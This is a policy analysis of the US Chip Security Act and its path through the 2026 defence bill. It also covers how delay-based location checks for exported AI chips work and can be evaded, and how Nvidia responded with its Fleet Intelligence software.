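The June amendment's limit on hardware requirements is narrower than the one in the 2025 drafts, which favors location checks. The drafts said that nothing directed Commerce to require a "hardware-based" mechanism. A ping check relies on a secret key stored in the chip, so a company could have argued that it was hardware-based too. The June wording covers only a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware", and a firmware update requires none. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require the secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures that Scher and Thiergart want, because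 those would require physical changes.

These limits leave Commerce free to act. They only define what the Act does not direct the Secretary to do, and a separate clause preserves his existing enforcement powers. In January 2026, BIS used its general powers to order laboratory tests without any new statute, and a Secretary could probably order ping checks the same way. The Act also gives a Secretary who does not want ping checks ample discretion to avoid them.

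### Complying without new technology

Rehman points out that Commerce, not the exporter, decides which mechanism is good enough. If Commerce accepted every option and let exporters pick the cheapest, their choice would depend on how they sell their chips.

- An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia already knows which servers it owns. It could certify periodically that all its chips were there, provided it controlled their operation, repair and disposal. It would need better records and perhaps a lawyer.
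- A chipmaker selling 10,000 chips to one foreign neocloud would have about 1,250 servers to check, at eight chips per server, probably all in one or two buildings. A few auditors could do that on a visit.
- A distributor selling 4,000 chips in batches of 40 would have 100 customers to visit, perhaps in a dozen countries. Here software is much cheaper, because one server can ping chips in many places and nobody has to fly anywhere.

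Under a permissive rule, then, software would be chosen over audits mainly for scattered small buyers. That would be useful, since many of the shell companies in the smuggling cases bought small batches. But the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, each involved a single big buyer, for which an audit looks cheap and adequate. The Super Micro defendants, however, allegedly used dummy servers and a hair dryer to defeat an audit.

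Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because a company that knows the inspection date can move incriminating things out, or convincing things in. She notes that nuclear inspectors use surprise visits alongside scheduled ones. She is right that nothing in the definition requires surprise, but the main clause requires "reliable verification". That gives BIS grounds to accept only audits that are done at short notice or that include switching the servers on. Depending on how strict BIS is, audits could become so burdensome that exporters prefer software, or the Act could become a paperwork requirement.

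Software would be convenient for the bureau, because CBO expects the committee's version to require only about ten more employees, who could not inspect every foreign data centre themselves. They could review a list of failed pings, but they could also review auditors' reports, and the exporters would pay for both.

Industry's main complaint is that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). That complaint doesn't apply to counting servers, so the more weight Commerce gave it, the more likely it would be to choose audits.

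Exporters might also adopt the technology in the hope of looser controls. The bills have always suggested that better security could lead to these, and the June amendment tells Commerce to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should be exportable to more countries. If a ping check spared a seller a licence application, it might pay for itself, and sellers would want it even if an audit would also satisfy the law. But the amendment only requires Commerce to develop incentives and report on them, and does not itself grant any such benefit.

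It also directs Commerce to identify and support research that would speed up the development of stronger mechanisms. The examples are mostly groundwork, such as clearer descriptions of the threats and better ways to trace a product throughout its life. The amendment sets aside no money for this research.

### How late stronger mechanisms could arrive

If the president signs the defence bill in mid-December 2026 and it contains Huizenga's June wording, Commerce's report would be due in July 2027, its draft rule in September 2027 and the basic requirement in December 2027.

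The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028. Commerce would then have two years, until December 2030, to require any mechanisms it had chosen. This is the four-year worst case that Rehman describes. But the June amendment has Commerce repeat the study every year for three more years, with two years to act on each study. The last study would be due in December 2031, and Commerce could act on it as late as December 2033, seven years after enactment.

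Even that limit could slip, because each two-year period starts when Commerce completes the study, so a study that is a year late pushes everything back by a year. If the studies are on time, December 2033 is the latest date on which Commerce could use this power, but the text says "may", so Commerce never has to use it. With the same signing date, the latest dates under the May 2025 bill would have been December 2027 for the first study and December 2029 for compulsory stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary found any appropriate.

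The current presidential term ends in January 2029, a few weeks after the first study is due, so a different administration would probably decide whether to act on it. Anyone deciding in 2027 whether to spend several years on tamper-resistant hardware would have to guess the preferences of a Commerce Secretary who has not yet been nominated. I expect few companies would make that investment because of this clause alone.

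Rehman stresses that the deadlines are the latest permitted dates and urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster. It could do so, since BIS would not need a year to write ping checks into a rule if it had already settled on them. But agencies writing rules on contested subjects seldom finish far ahead of a statutory deadline, and this timetable includes a study, public consultation and a comment period.

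### The waiver and the optional registry

The May 2025 bills gave Commerce no way to suspend the requirements. The July and August 2025 drafts added one, but Commerce first had to issue a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If that failed to deal with competition from foreign chips, Commerce could waive the Act after giving Congress seven days' notice.

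The June 2026 waiver has stricter conditions. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. He must find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that his existing powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. He must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance, though Congress could not veto the waiver.

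Opponents of the Act are already making the underlying argument. In a Townhall article, a former congressman notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those chips stayed in China, where American sellers already face tight limits, so the figure is weak evidence about whether a location check in Malaysia would lose Nvidia a sale. If Huawei began selling in volume in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, the waiver would become a real possibility, and anyone selling verification tools to exporters could lose the legal basis for their market with a month's notice.

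Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip, a power that has changed little from the first bill to the June amendment. The 2025 text let Commerce demand this information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment extends that to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. The drafters seem to have been unsure what the record would be, since the August 2025 draft still contains the bracketed query "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

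Rehman wants the registry to be compulsory, partly because its records could later help verify a treaty. She is also right that it would help enforcement, since a serial number that turns up in China is much more useful to an investigator who can see who last had the chip. A registry would create modest, predictable demand for databases and ways to keep them accurate, and it would work with audits as well as pings. But the act as drafted leaves BIS to decide whether to build the registry, and the registry would not cover chips in the United States.

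### From Gain AI to the 2026 defence bill

Congress passes few stand-alone bills on technology, so sponsors try to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for half a century. This sometimes fails, as it did with the proposal later known as the Gain AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China. Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the requirement in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The Senate's defence bill contained it in October 2025, but the final bill did not. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it, with White House support, and that Senator Jim Banks, who championed it, put the company's spending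 at $5 million.

Gain AI was dropped while negotiators were merging the House and Senate versions. Administrations typically lobby for final changes at that stage, often in private, and the Chip Security Act had to get through the same stage a year later.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), on 15 June 2026. A month later, news came that the manager's amendment, a package of changes offered by the senators in charge of the bill, would include the Chip Security Act. It would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports to China, and the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allies into line on chipmaking equipment. One news report, reproduced in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), summarised the Chip Security Act as requiring businesses to track their chips abroad. Rocco's *Senate NDAA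 Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* described it more carefully as requiring mechanisms to detect smuggling, which would cover audits.

The defence bill then stalled in the Senate, where Democrats voted against opening debate because of its cost and the Iran war. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only committee approval (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House bill had nothing comparable to the Senate amendment's ban on exporting some of the strongest chips to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The chip measures therefore depended on private negotiation between the chambers.

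Two things improved their chances in November. Democrats won control of the next Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. Nvidia also came under much closer scrutiny after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days over personal conduct that, Eastland reports, involved a Singaporean company under export investigation. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors from both parties using the affair to press for all three bills. Representative Bill Foster, Huizenga's Democratic partner on the Chip Security Act, wrote that it was time to get it "across the finish line". The White House had given lawmakers technical comments on some of the measures but had not endorsed them. In 2025, by contrast, it backed the effort to strip Gain AI.

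Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last hold-out. He first signalled his support on 3 December 2026, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills.

On 4 December 2026 the Act was still not law. Negotiators had not released the final text, though Eastland's sources expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. If the defence bill somehow failed before the new Congress convened on 3 January, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the Act.

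Eastland's sources also said that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". A single word determines whether a rule "includes" a reporting duty or "may include" one, and whether the text says "shall" or "may" for stronger mechanisms. Negotiators could therefore settle both questions either way and still describe the changes as minimal.

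## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

An exporter that had to do more than count servers would probably use the ping-based check on the House's list, which researchers call delay-based location verification. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) showed how to apply this idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

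IAPS found that finding an unknown chip anywhere in the world is hard, and an owner who wants to mislead the search has several ways to do it. Confirming that a chip is not in China, which is mostly what export enforcers need, is much easier. It can take as little as one trusted computer that is near the chip and far from China.

### One check, step by step

A check involves the AI chip, the ordinary processor in the same server, and a trusted landmark server. The steps below broadly follow an unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which builds on the IAPS report.

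1. The chipmaker stores a secret key in the chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the certificate can confirm the signature without learning the key.
2. The chip's owner lets the server connect to the landmark. Data centres usually block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner has to change the firewall settings.
3. The landmark sends a long random number and starts timing.
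4. The AI chip signs the number with its key. The ordinary processor passes the signature on, because most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves.
5. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature matches the chip's certificate.
6. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Congestion can only slow a reply down, so the quickest one is the most informative.
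7. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance. If several landmarks do this, the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old reply. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock.

Signing a challenge in this way is called attestation, and cloud companies already sell it for a different purpose, letting customers confirm that a rented GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes how to generate a 32-byte random number and collect a GPU's signed evidence, and Intel offers a similar service for Nvidia's H100 and B200. When the security company CENSUS tested attestation on H100s in Google's cloud, the main steps worked as expected. But CENSUS could not independently check the firmware that everything else depends on, so customers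 have to trust the manufacturer.

Attestation by itself establishes which chip is replying, and it would work equally well from Malaysia or Shenzhen. The timing supplies the location.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The limit on distance is

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

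Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a correct reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Signals travel through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so, ignoring processing time, the chip can be no more than 200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. A radio or laser link could be faster than fibre, so a cautious enforcer would use the vacuum speed of light, 300,000 km per second, which gives 600 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre and more than 17 milliseconds by any means, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

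The same reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, also falls inside both circles. If a licence covered only one of the two countries, this check would need a second landmark.

An enforcer can also set a cut-off time based on the distance to China. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal cannot make that return trip in less than about 13 milliseconds. Any chip that replies to the Singapore landmark faster than that is outside mainland China and Hainan. A slower reply would leave the chip's location uncertain, and its owner would have to explain the delay.

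Each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to 100 km at fibre speed, so an enforcer who subtracts too much processing time makes the circle of possible locations too small and might clear a smuggled chip. Subtracting nothing avoids that error, but if signing took 20 milliseconds, every chip that really was in Singapore would miss the cut-off. The sensible choice is to subtract the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, which someone has to measure for each model.

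IAPS tried the calculation on real timings between data centres, with Osaka as the nearest landmark. Messages from Tokyo took an average of 4.665 milliseconds one way, which would place a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka. That excludes Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km away. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 4,848 km. That circle covers Japan and much of China, so a chip resold in Shanghai would not pass the check.

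If the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle in the Tokyo example grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai falls just inside it, so an honest Japanese company would fail the test. After a moderate amount of experimenting, IAPS thought this stricter calculation might fail to clear legitimate chips more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this case. In general, the method depends heavily on having landmarks close to the data centres.

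### Can someone make a chip look closer than it is?

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels through Stockholm and Munich, covering about 11,050 km instead of 7,500. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

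Some designs try to use calibration to narrow the location estimate when replies are slow. Landmarks at known places ping one another, and software fits a curve relating delay to distance. In the design note's version, about 95 percent of the observed points fall below the curve. The resulting circles are smaller and more useful, but they depend on how the internet usually behaves rather than on physical limits.

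The method's supporters appear to disagree about whether a chip can be made to look closer than it is, but they are describing different calculations. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an attacker can add delay but never remove it, so interference can only make the possible area larger and more suspicious. IAPS, and later Avellar and Grunewald, warn that an owner with a fast private line can shorten the delay and make a chip look closer than it is. Their warning applies to estimates calibrated to the usual delay, because a private line can be faster than usual. Dorsey's argument holds for a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no line can exceed.

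Adding delay is a serious problem only if the enforcer is trying to work out where the chip is. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which researchers used added delay to shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, and went undetected 74 percent of the time. If the rule is only that the chip must respond within a set time, added delay makes it fail the check.

Distance from China makes a chip's location easier to check in the places where most of the known smuggling took place. Bangkok is more than 800 km from the Chinese border, and Malaysia is further, so a landmark in the same city leaves a wide margin for error. Taiwan is much harder because the Chinese coast is close. The design note recommends dense landmark coverage there and in South Korea.

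Estimates of the number of landmarks needed worldwide vary with the task. IAPS thought several dozen at most would be enough to rule out a chip being in a restricted country. Its later estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500. The landmarks could be rented servers in existing data centres.

### The H100 prototype and later trials

Transformer, Dorsey, and Avellar and Grunewald all refer to a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100, but none of them says who built it or gives its accuracy. Transformer reports that the landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a service anyone can rent. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". The demonstration is decent evidence that an existing H100 can take part in a location check, but very little evidence of how precise the check would be or how hard it would be for a smuggler to fool.

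CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes statistical methods for combining estimates from several landmarks to find the most likely area. Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, according to the design note. Sheng and colleagues, in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), located machines within 100 km over much of the area they tested, and the design note says they used 450 landmarks in the United States. These academic tests located ordinary computers whose owners were not hiding their location.

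The most detailed trial on AI hardware is a preprint by Alpay and Alpay (2026), *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed. They took the timing measurements with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices whose positions volunteers and institutions have registered.

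- A Blackwell B200 replied to 169 devices. The researchers threw out one device that had reported a physically impossible time, and the others placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed site. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km.
- An older V100 came out within 270 km of its declared site. Its nearest honest landmark was further away, and the limit was correspondingly looser.
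- In another run, with replies from only 30 landmarks, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test accepted the claimed site in Sofia, but it could not rule out Reykjavik.

In the first two runs, the test also rejected all 11 false locations the researchers tried. Much the same method gave results ranging from 44 km to continental scale. That range is probably the most useful finding for a regulator, because it shows how much the results depend on the landmarks.

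These trials did not test the full check, because the devices timed replies from a network port on the host machine rather than a message signed by the GPU. The difference does not matter if the host and the GPU are in the same building, but a smuggler would try to separate them. No published test has yet measured accuracy on signed replies from export-controlled chips while someone tries to cheat.

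### Where the check fails

A chip that is switched off or in transit cannot reply, as the smuggling cases have shown. The design note would close part of that gap by requiring owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. Honest owners will also miss checks because of power cuts or badly configured firewalls, so the note recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of missed checks over hours or days. This also gives smugglers hours or days before a chip is flagged.

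The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If somebody copied the key, a different machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place, and the timing would not reveal the substitution. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Mulligan that Nvidia's documents describe the key as stored on the chip itself, and that extracting it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), are less confident, because the owner can keep physical access to the chip indefinitely.

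One proposal is to identify a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which can't be copied the way an identifying number can. The method recognised the same GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay use a similar fingerprint, based on tiny differences in how quickly each part of a GPU reaches its memory. The fingerprint stayed stable through six hours at full load and distinguished two GPUs every time, but the two were different products, which are easier to tell apart. An enforcer would need to distinguish one H100 from ten thousand others, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research to claim that this is possible.

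A chip in a forbidden place can't hide its location by forwarding its messages through a computer in Malaysia, because the signal still has to travel the whole way and the delay reveals it. Passing the landmark's challenge to a legitimate chip in Malaysia also fails if the landmark requires a signature from one particular key. Relaying becomes dangerous if that key has leaked, or if the system accepts an unsigned reply from the server in place of the chip's own. The design note gives this as a reason to keep the ordinary processor from copying the GPU's credentials or using them remotely. Newer products put the two processors close together, which makes them harder to separate.

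Alpay and Alpay's claim that their fingerprint solves the relay problem without a key seems too strong. Reading the B200's full memory layout takes about 2.5 seconds, far too long for the timed reply, so they measure the timing and the fingerprint separately and later bind the two measurements together in one record.

The landmarks can also fail. They are ordinary servers, and attackers who take one over can report any time they choose. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues designed their system to tolerate some dishonest participants. In the B200 trial, a bad reading was found and discarded, though no attacker was involved. If a system only has to show that a chip is outside China, its operators can also avoid placing landmarks in China, where they would be easiest to seize.

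### Why not use GPS?

GPS is accurate to a few metres, compared with perhaps 100 km for the chosen method, but its signals often do not get through the walls of a data centre. A GPS receiver also has no good way to tell a real signal from a fake one. IAPS cites researchers who built a device for faking GPS for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Internet addresses and nearby wireless networks can also reveal a machine's location, but an owner can disguise those too.

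All of these methods rely on the chip, or a system its owner can influence, to report the chip's location. In a delay-based check, the landmark works out the location from a quantity the owner can only partly control. Better satellite signals might eventually help a little. The design note suggests that data centres near a border could add an antenna for Galileo, the European satellite system, which can now authenticate its signals.

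### Compared with people and paperwork

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check where chips are. "Established" means that export enforcers or another inspection regime already use the method.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed | Mostly labour or technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Labour, partly automated |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Labour |
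| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Labour and existing cameras |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Labour |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Labour and shipping |
| Delay-based check | Novel | High | Not invasive | Technology |

The last column, which is not part of Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, is a judgement about what the exporter or the government would have to buy. Two of the six methods are novel, but only the delay-based check requires anyone to develop something new for the chip.

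Documents are the weakest evidence of a chip's location because a smuggler with moderate resources can forge them. Tracing a sample of chips through invoices, air waybills and warehouse logs may still catch a careless exporter, and software could do much of the document review.

Even when stickers are genuine, inspectors often have no list to check them against. BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but its rules do not generally require buyers to keep inventories of what they hold now. Certain approved data centres are an exception and must report twice a year.

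A video inspection costs less than a visit but is easier to fake, especially now that software can generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. For permanent monitoring, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. They also note, as a warning, that the agency's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

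Under a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and order the buyer to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of a buyer's chips had gone to China, 20 requests would have about an 88 percent chance of selecting at least one of them. The disruption should be modest, since a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs found that their data centre already replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica, and the registry does not exist.

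The delay-based check is the only method that combines a high rating with no need for access to the building. Avellar and Grunewald define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced entities with links to a state. The rating deserves some caution because it reflects their judgement rather than tests, and they describe several ways to evade the check. IAPS was more modest, expecting the method to deter companies that fear being caught but mainly to raise costs for a government that did not mind being caught.

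Each method covers a gap in another, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining them, running delay-based checks all the time and visiting when something looks wrong. They also describe a stronger form of inspection, in which the inspector uses serial numbers as a first screen and then requests attestation from a powered-on chip. This takes more time and resources than reading labels, but the technology is already in the chip and needs no landmarks. An enforcer might reasonably rely on these inspections alone, in which case export controls would create work for auditors but hardly any for engineers.

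A March 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) sets out a standard format for recording which country a machine is in. One of the methods it lists for establishing the country is sending a human auditor.

### What exists, and what somebody still has to build

The parts needed to build a prototype already exist, as the H100 demonstration shows. H100s and B200s have keys and can attest, cloud companies rent out servers in the right cities, and the methods for turning delays into distances are more than a decade old.

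A dependable system needs a firmware update and new software. Avellar and Grunewald list secure key storage, a narrow interface through which the chip answers landmarks, and a program to handle the communication. Only the chipmaker can issue the firmware, so an outside developer cannot offer BIS the whole system on its own. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the company has since built location software on the same principle, starting with Blackwell because its attestation features are stronger than those of earlier chips. IAPS thinks AMD's chips probably have the necessary security processor too.

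Stronger guarantees would require new hardware, such as a key that survives a determined physical attack or a chip that will not run until it has confirmed its location. That chip would probably need a reliable built-in clock so that it could detect an overdue check itself.

Forecasts of how long it would take to introduce location checks range from six months to four years. An IAPS estimate in Transformer puts a systematic rollout at as little as six months, while Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year. Scher and Thiergart consider ping-based tracking highly feasible but expect it to take two to four years, which may partly reflect their focus on treaties between states. They also suspect that the H100's defence against reinstalling old firmware is too weak. If so, an update could not fully secure the chips already sold, and the stronger version of the check would have to wait for new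 ones.

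## How have chipmakers responded to the pressure?

A location check needs firmware that only the chipmaker can issue, and American chipmakers did not want a law requiring such checks. Their trade associations opposed the Chip Security Act in July 2025 and again in March 2026. Meanwhile, Nvidia wrote software that can estimate which country its chips are in, offered it free to customers, and announced in November 2026 that some foreign customers would have to use it.

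### Would tracking give attackers a way in?

The fullest statement of the security objection is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), so Reber was presumably trying to reassure foreign buyers as well as influence Congress. He argued that building a remote "kill switch" into GPUs would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The same chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a built-in off switch would give all these systems a common point of failure.

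Reber's example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in this access method in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group. The Center thinks the Act would repeat the mistake. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who broke the security mechanism might learn where American military computers are or shut them down, and older chips could carry the weakness for years.

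This is a good argument against kill switches, but it hardly applies to checking a chip's location by timing its reply. As Transformer points out, a delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and the Act requires neither. The landmark server receives no information about the work the chip is doing. The Center was responding to the first version of the Act and reasonably worried about its clause on changing how smuggled chips work, which the drafters later dropped. Reber's position allows for a location check, since he did not object to "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as those that find a lost phone.

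Some risk remains, because a database of where thousands of AI chips are would be worth stealing, and any program that connects a server to the outside world gives a data centre one more thing to protect. But operators already accept those risks when they use cloud-based monitoring tools, and Nvidia soon began offering them such a tool.

### Would it work, and would buyers accept it?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other industry bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation. On 3 March 2026, three weeks before the committee voted, SIA president John Neuffer more bluntly opposed blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that he considered untested and potentially infeasible (SIA, 2026).

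By then it was hard to defend the claim that location checks were "infeasible". Eastland counts Nvidia among the companies behind that claim, and Nvidia had been demonstrating location software in private since 2025. "Untested" was and remains a fair objection, since no published trial has tested the full check against an owner who cheats. Landmark servers also can't reach data centres that are deliberately kept off the internet. The right response is to run trials and audit the isolated sites. The bill's later versions leave room for both, but industry got only part of what it asked for, because it wanted the review before the law.

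Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, worries more about customers. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free" if Congress passed the Act. He calls foreign doubts about the security of American technology unfounded, but notes that some governments already act on them, for instance by banning certain US software from official use. Flynn concedes that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but he objects to a government mandate, which he thinks buyers would see as American control over their computers.

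Some companies disagree. After the committee vote, a group of them sent a letter supporting the Act and vehemently disputing the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad, according to NBC News. The Act's supporters argue that it would help exporters, because the United States could allow sales to countries such as Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He fears that the new licensing rules are "vilifying an entire region" and slowing down honest customers, but he would gladly promise to install Nvidia's tracking software if that helped those customers get approved. He is only one reseller, but his answer suggests that some buyers are choosing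 between tracked chips and no chips at all. Their choice would change if a Chinese company could offer something comparable, but in 2025 Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind in quality and scale. Neither Flynn nor Neuffer estimates how many sales a tracking requirement would cost.

The objection about cost is the weakest one, at least for software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects security mechanisms to need extra components and power and to slow chips slightly, which adds up across a large data centre. That would be true of some hardware mechanisms. For a delay-based check, IAPS researchers cited by Transformer estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips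 sold to China and its region in the three months to October 2026, so even the higher figure is about half a percent of that quarter's sales. The estimates come from people who favour location checks, but the conclusion would hold even if they were several times too low. The estimates also leave out the staff needed to investigate failed checks, which may well be the larger expense.

Flynn would rather give BIS more money and staff. That is sensible, but the extra agents would still need to know which data centres to visit.

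### What Nvidia built

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to indicate which country a chip is operating in. In its own announcement, Nvidia described an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their GPUs, and repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. TechSpot doubted the software's value against smuggling because smugglers could decline to install it.

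Nvidia released the service to all customers on 11 May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. An operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, speed, memory use and error reports, along with details of the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, or saves them to a file on offline machines. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what data it sends. The agent can read settings but cannot change them, and Nvidia says it collects only data about the machine.

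The service also checks each GPU's integrity once a day, or whenever the operator asks, and the replica servers in the Super Micro case could not have passed this check. According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built that firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

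This check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and Nvidia later added the still older A100. Nvidia did not offer attestation for Hopper chips or the A100. Most of the smuggling cases that prosecutors have described in detail involve these older chips. H100s can attest through other services, including Google's and Intel's, so the chip alone does not explain the gap in Nvidia's product. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was examining options for older generations.

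### Where does the location come from?

In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would time messages between the chip and servers run by Nvidia, and that it would be as accurate as other internet-based services. A location estimate with that accuracy could probably distinguish Malaysia from China, but would be less reliable near a border.

Nvidia's later technical documents cover temperature in much more detail than location. In the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly enrolled machine is "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, a state or a country. In version 1.4.1 Nvidia removed manual assignment and had the agent assign zones instead. But *Releases*, Nvidia's list of changes to the agent, includes one that lets the user set the zone in the agent. The zone therefore appears to be whatever the operator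 declares.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes also mention a separate location entry for each machine but don't explain how the service fills it in. The entry could come from how long the machine takes to reply to Nvidia's server, from its internet address, or from something the operator typed. A smuggler can easily falsify the address or the typed entry. The reply time is much harder to falsify, but only if the GPU itself signs the reply.

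Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature would stop a neocloud from editing the report before showing it to an inspector, but it would not make the reported location more accurate.

### The November 2026 requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, and that it would keep sending people to customers' sites to check that products were still there. BIS would see the results when it inspected a data centre. TecnoAndroid (2026), an Italian technology site, noted that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method it would use to verify location during these audits. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the company also did not disclose any penalty for refusing.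 Refusing to sell to neoclouds that did not comply would be a severe penalty, but Nvidia has not publicly committed to this.

The requirement applies to companies that rent out computing power. It presumably would not cover the small resellers and university buyers in other smuggling cases, or a shell company that never claimed to be a cloud business.

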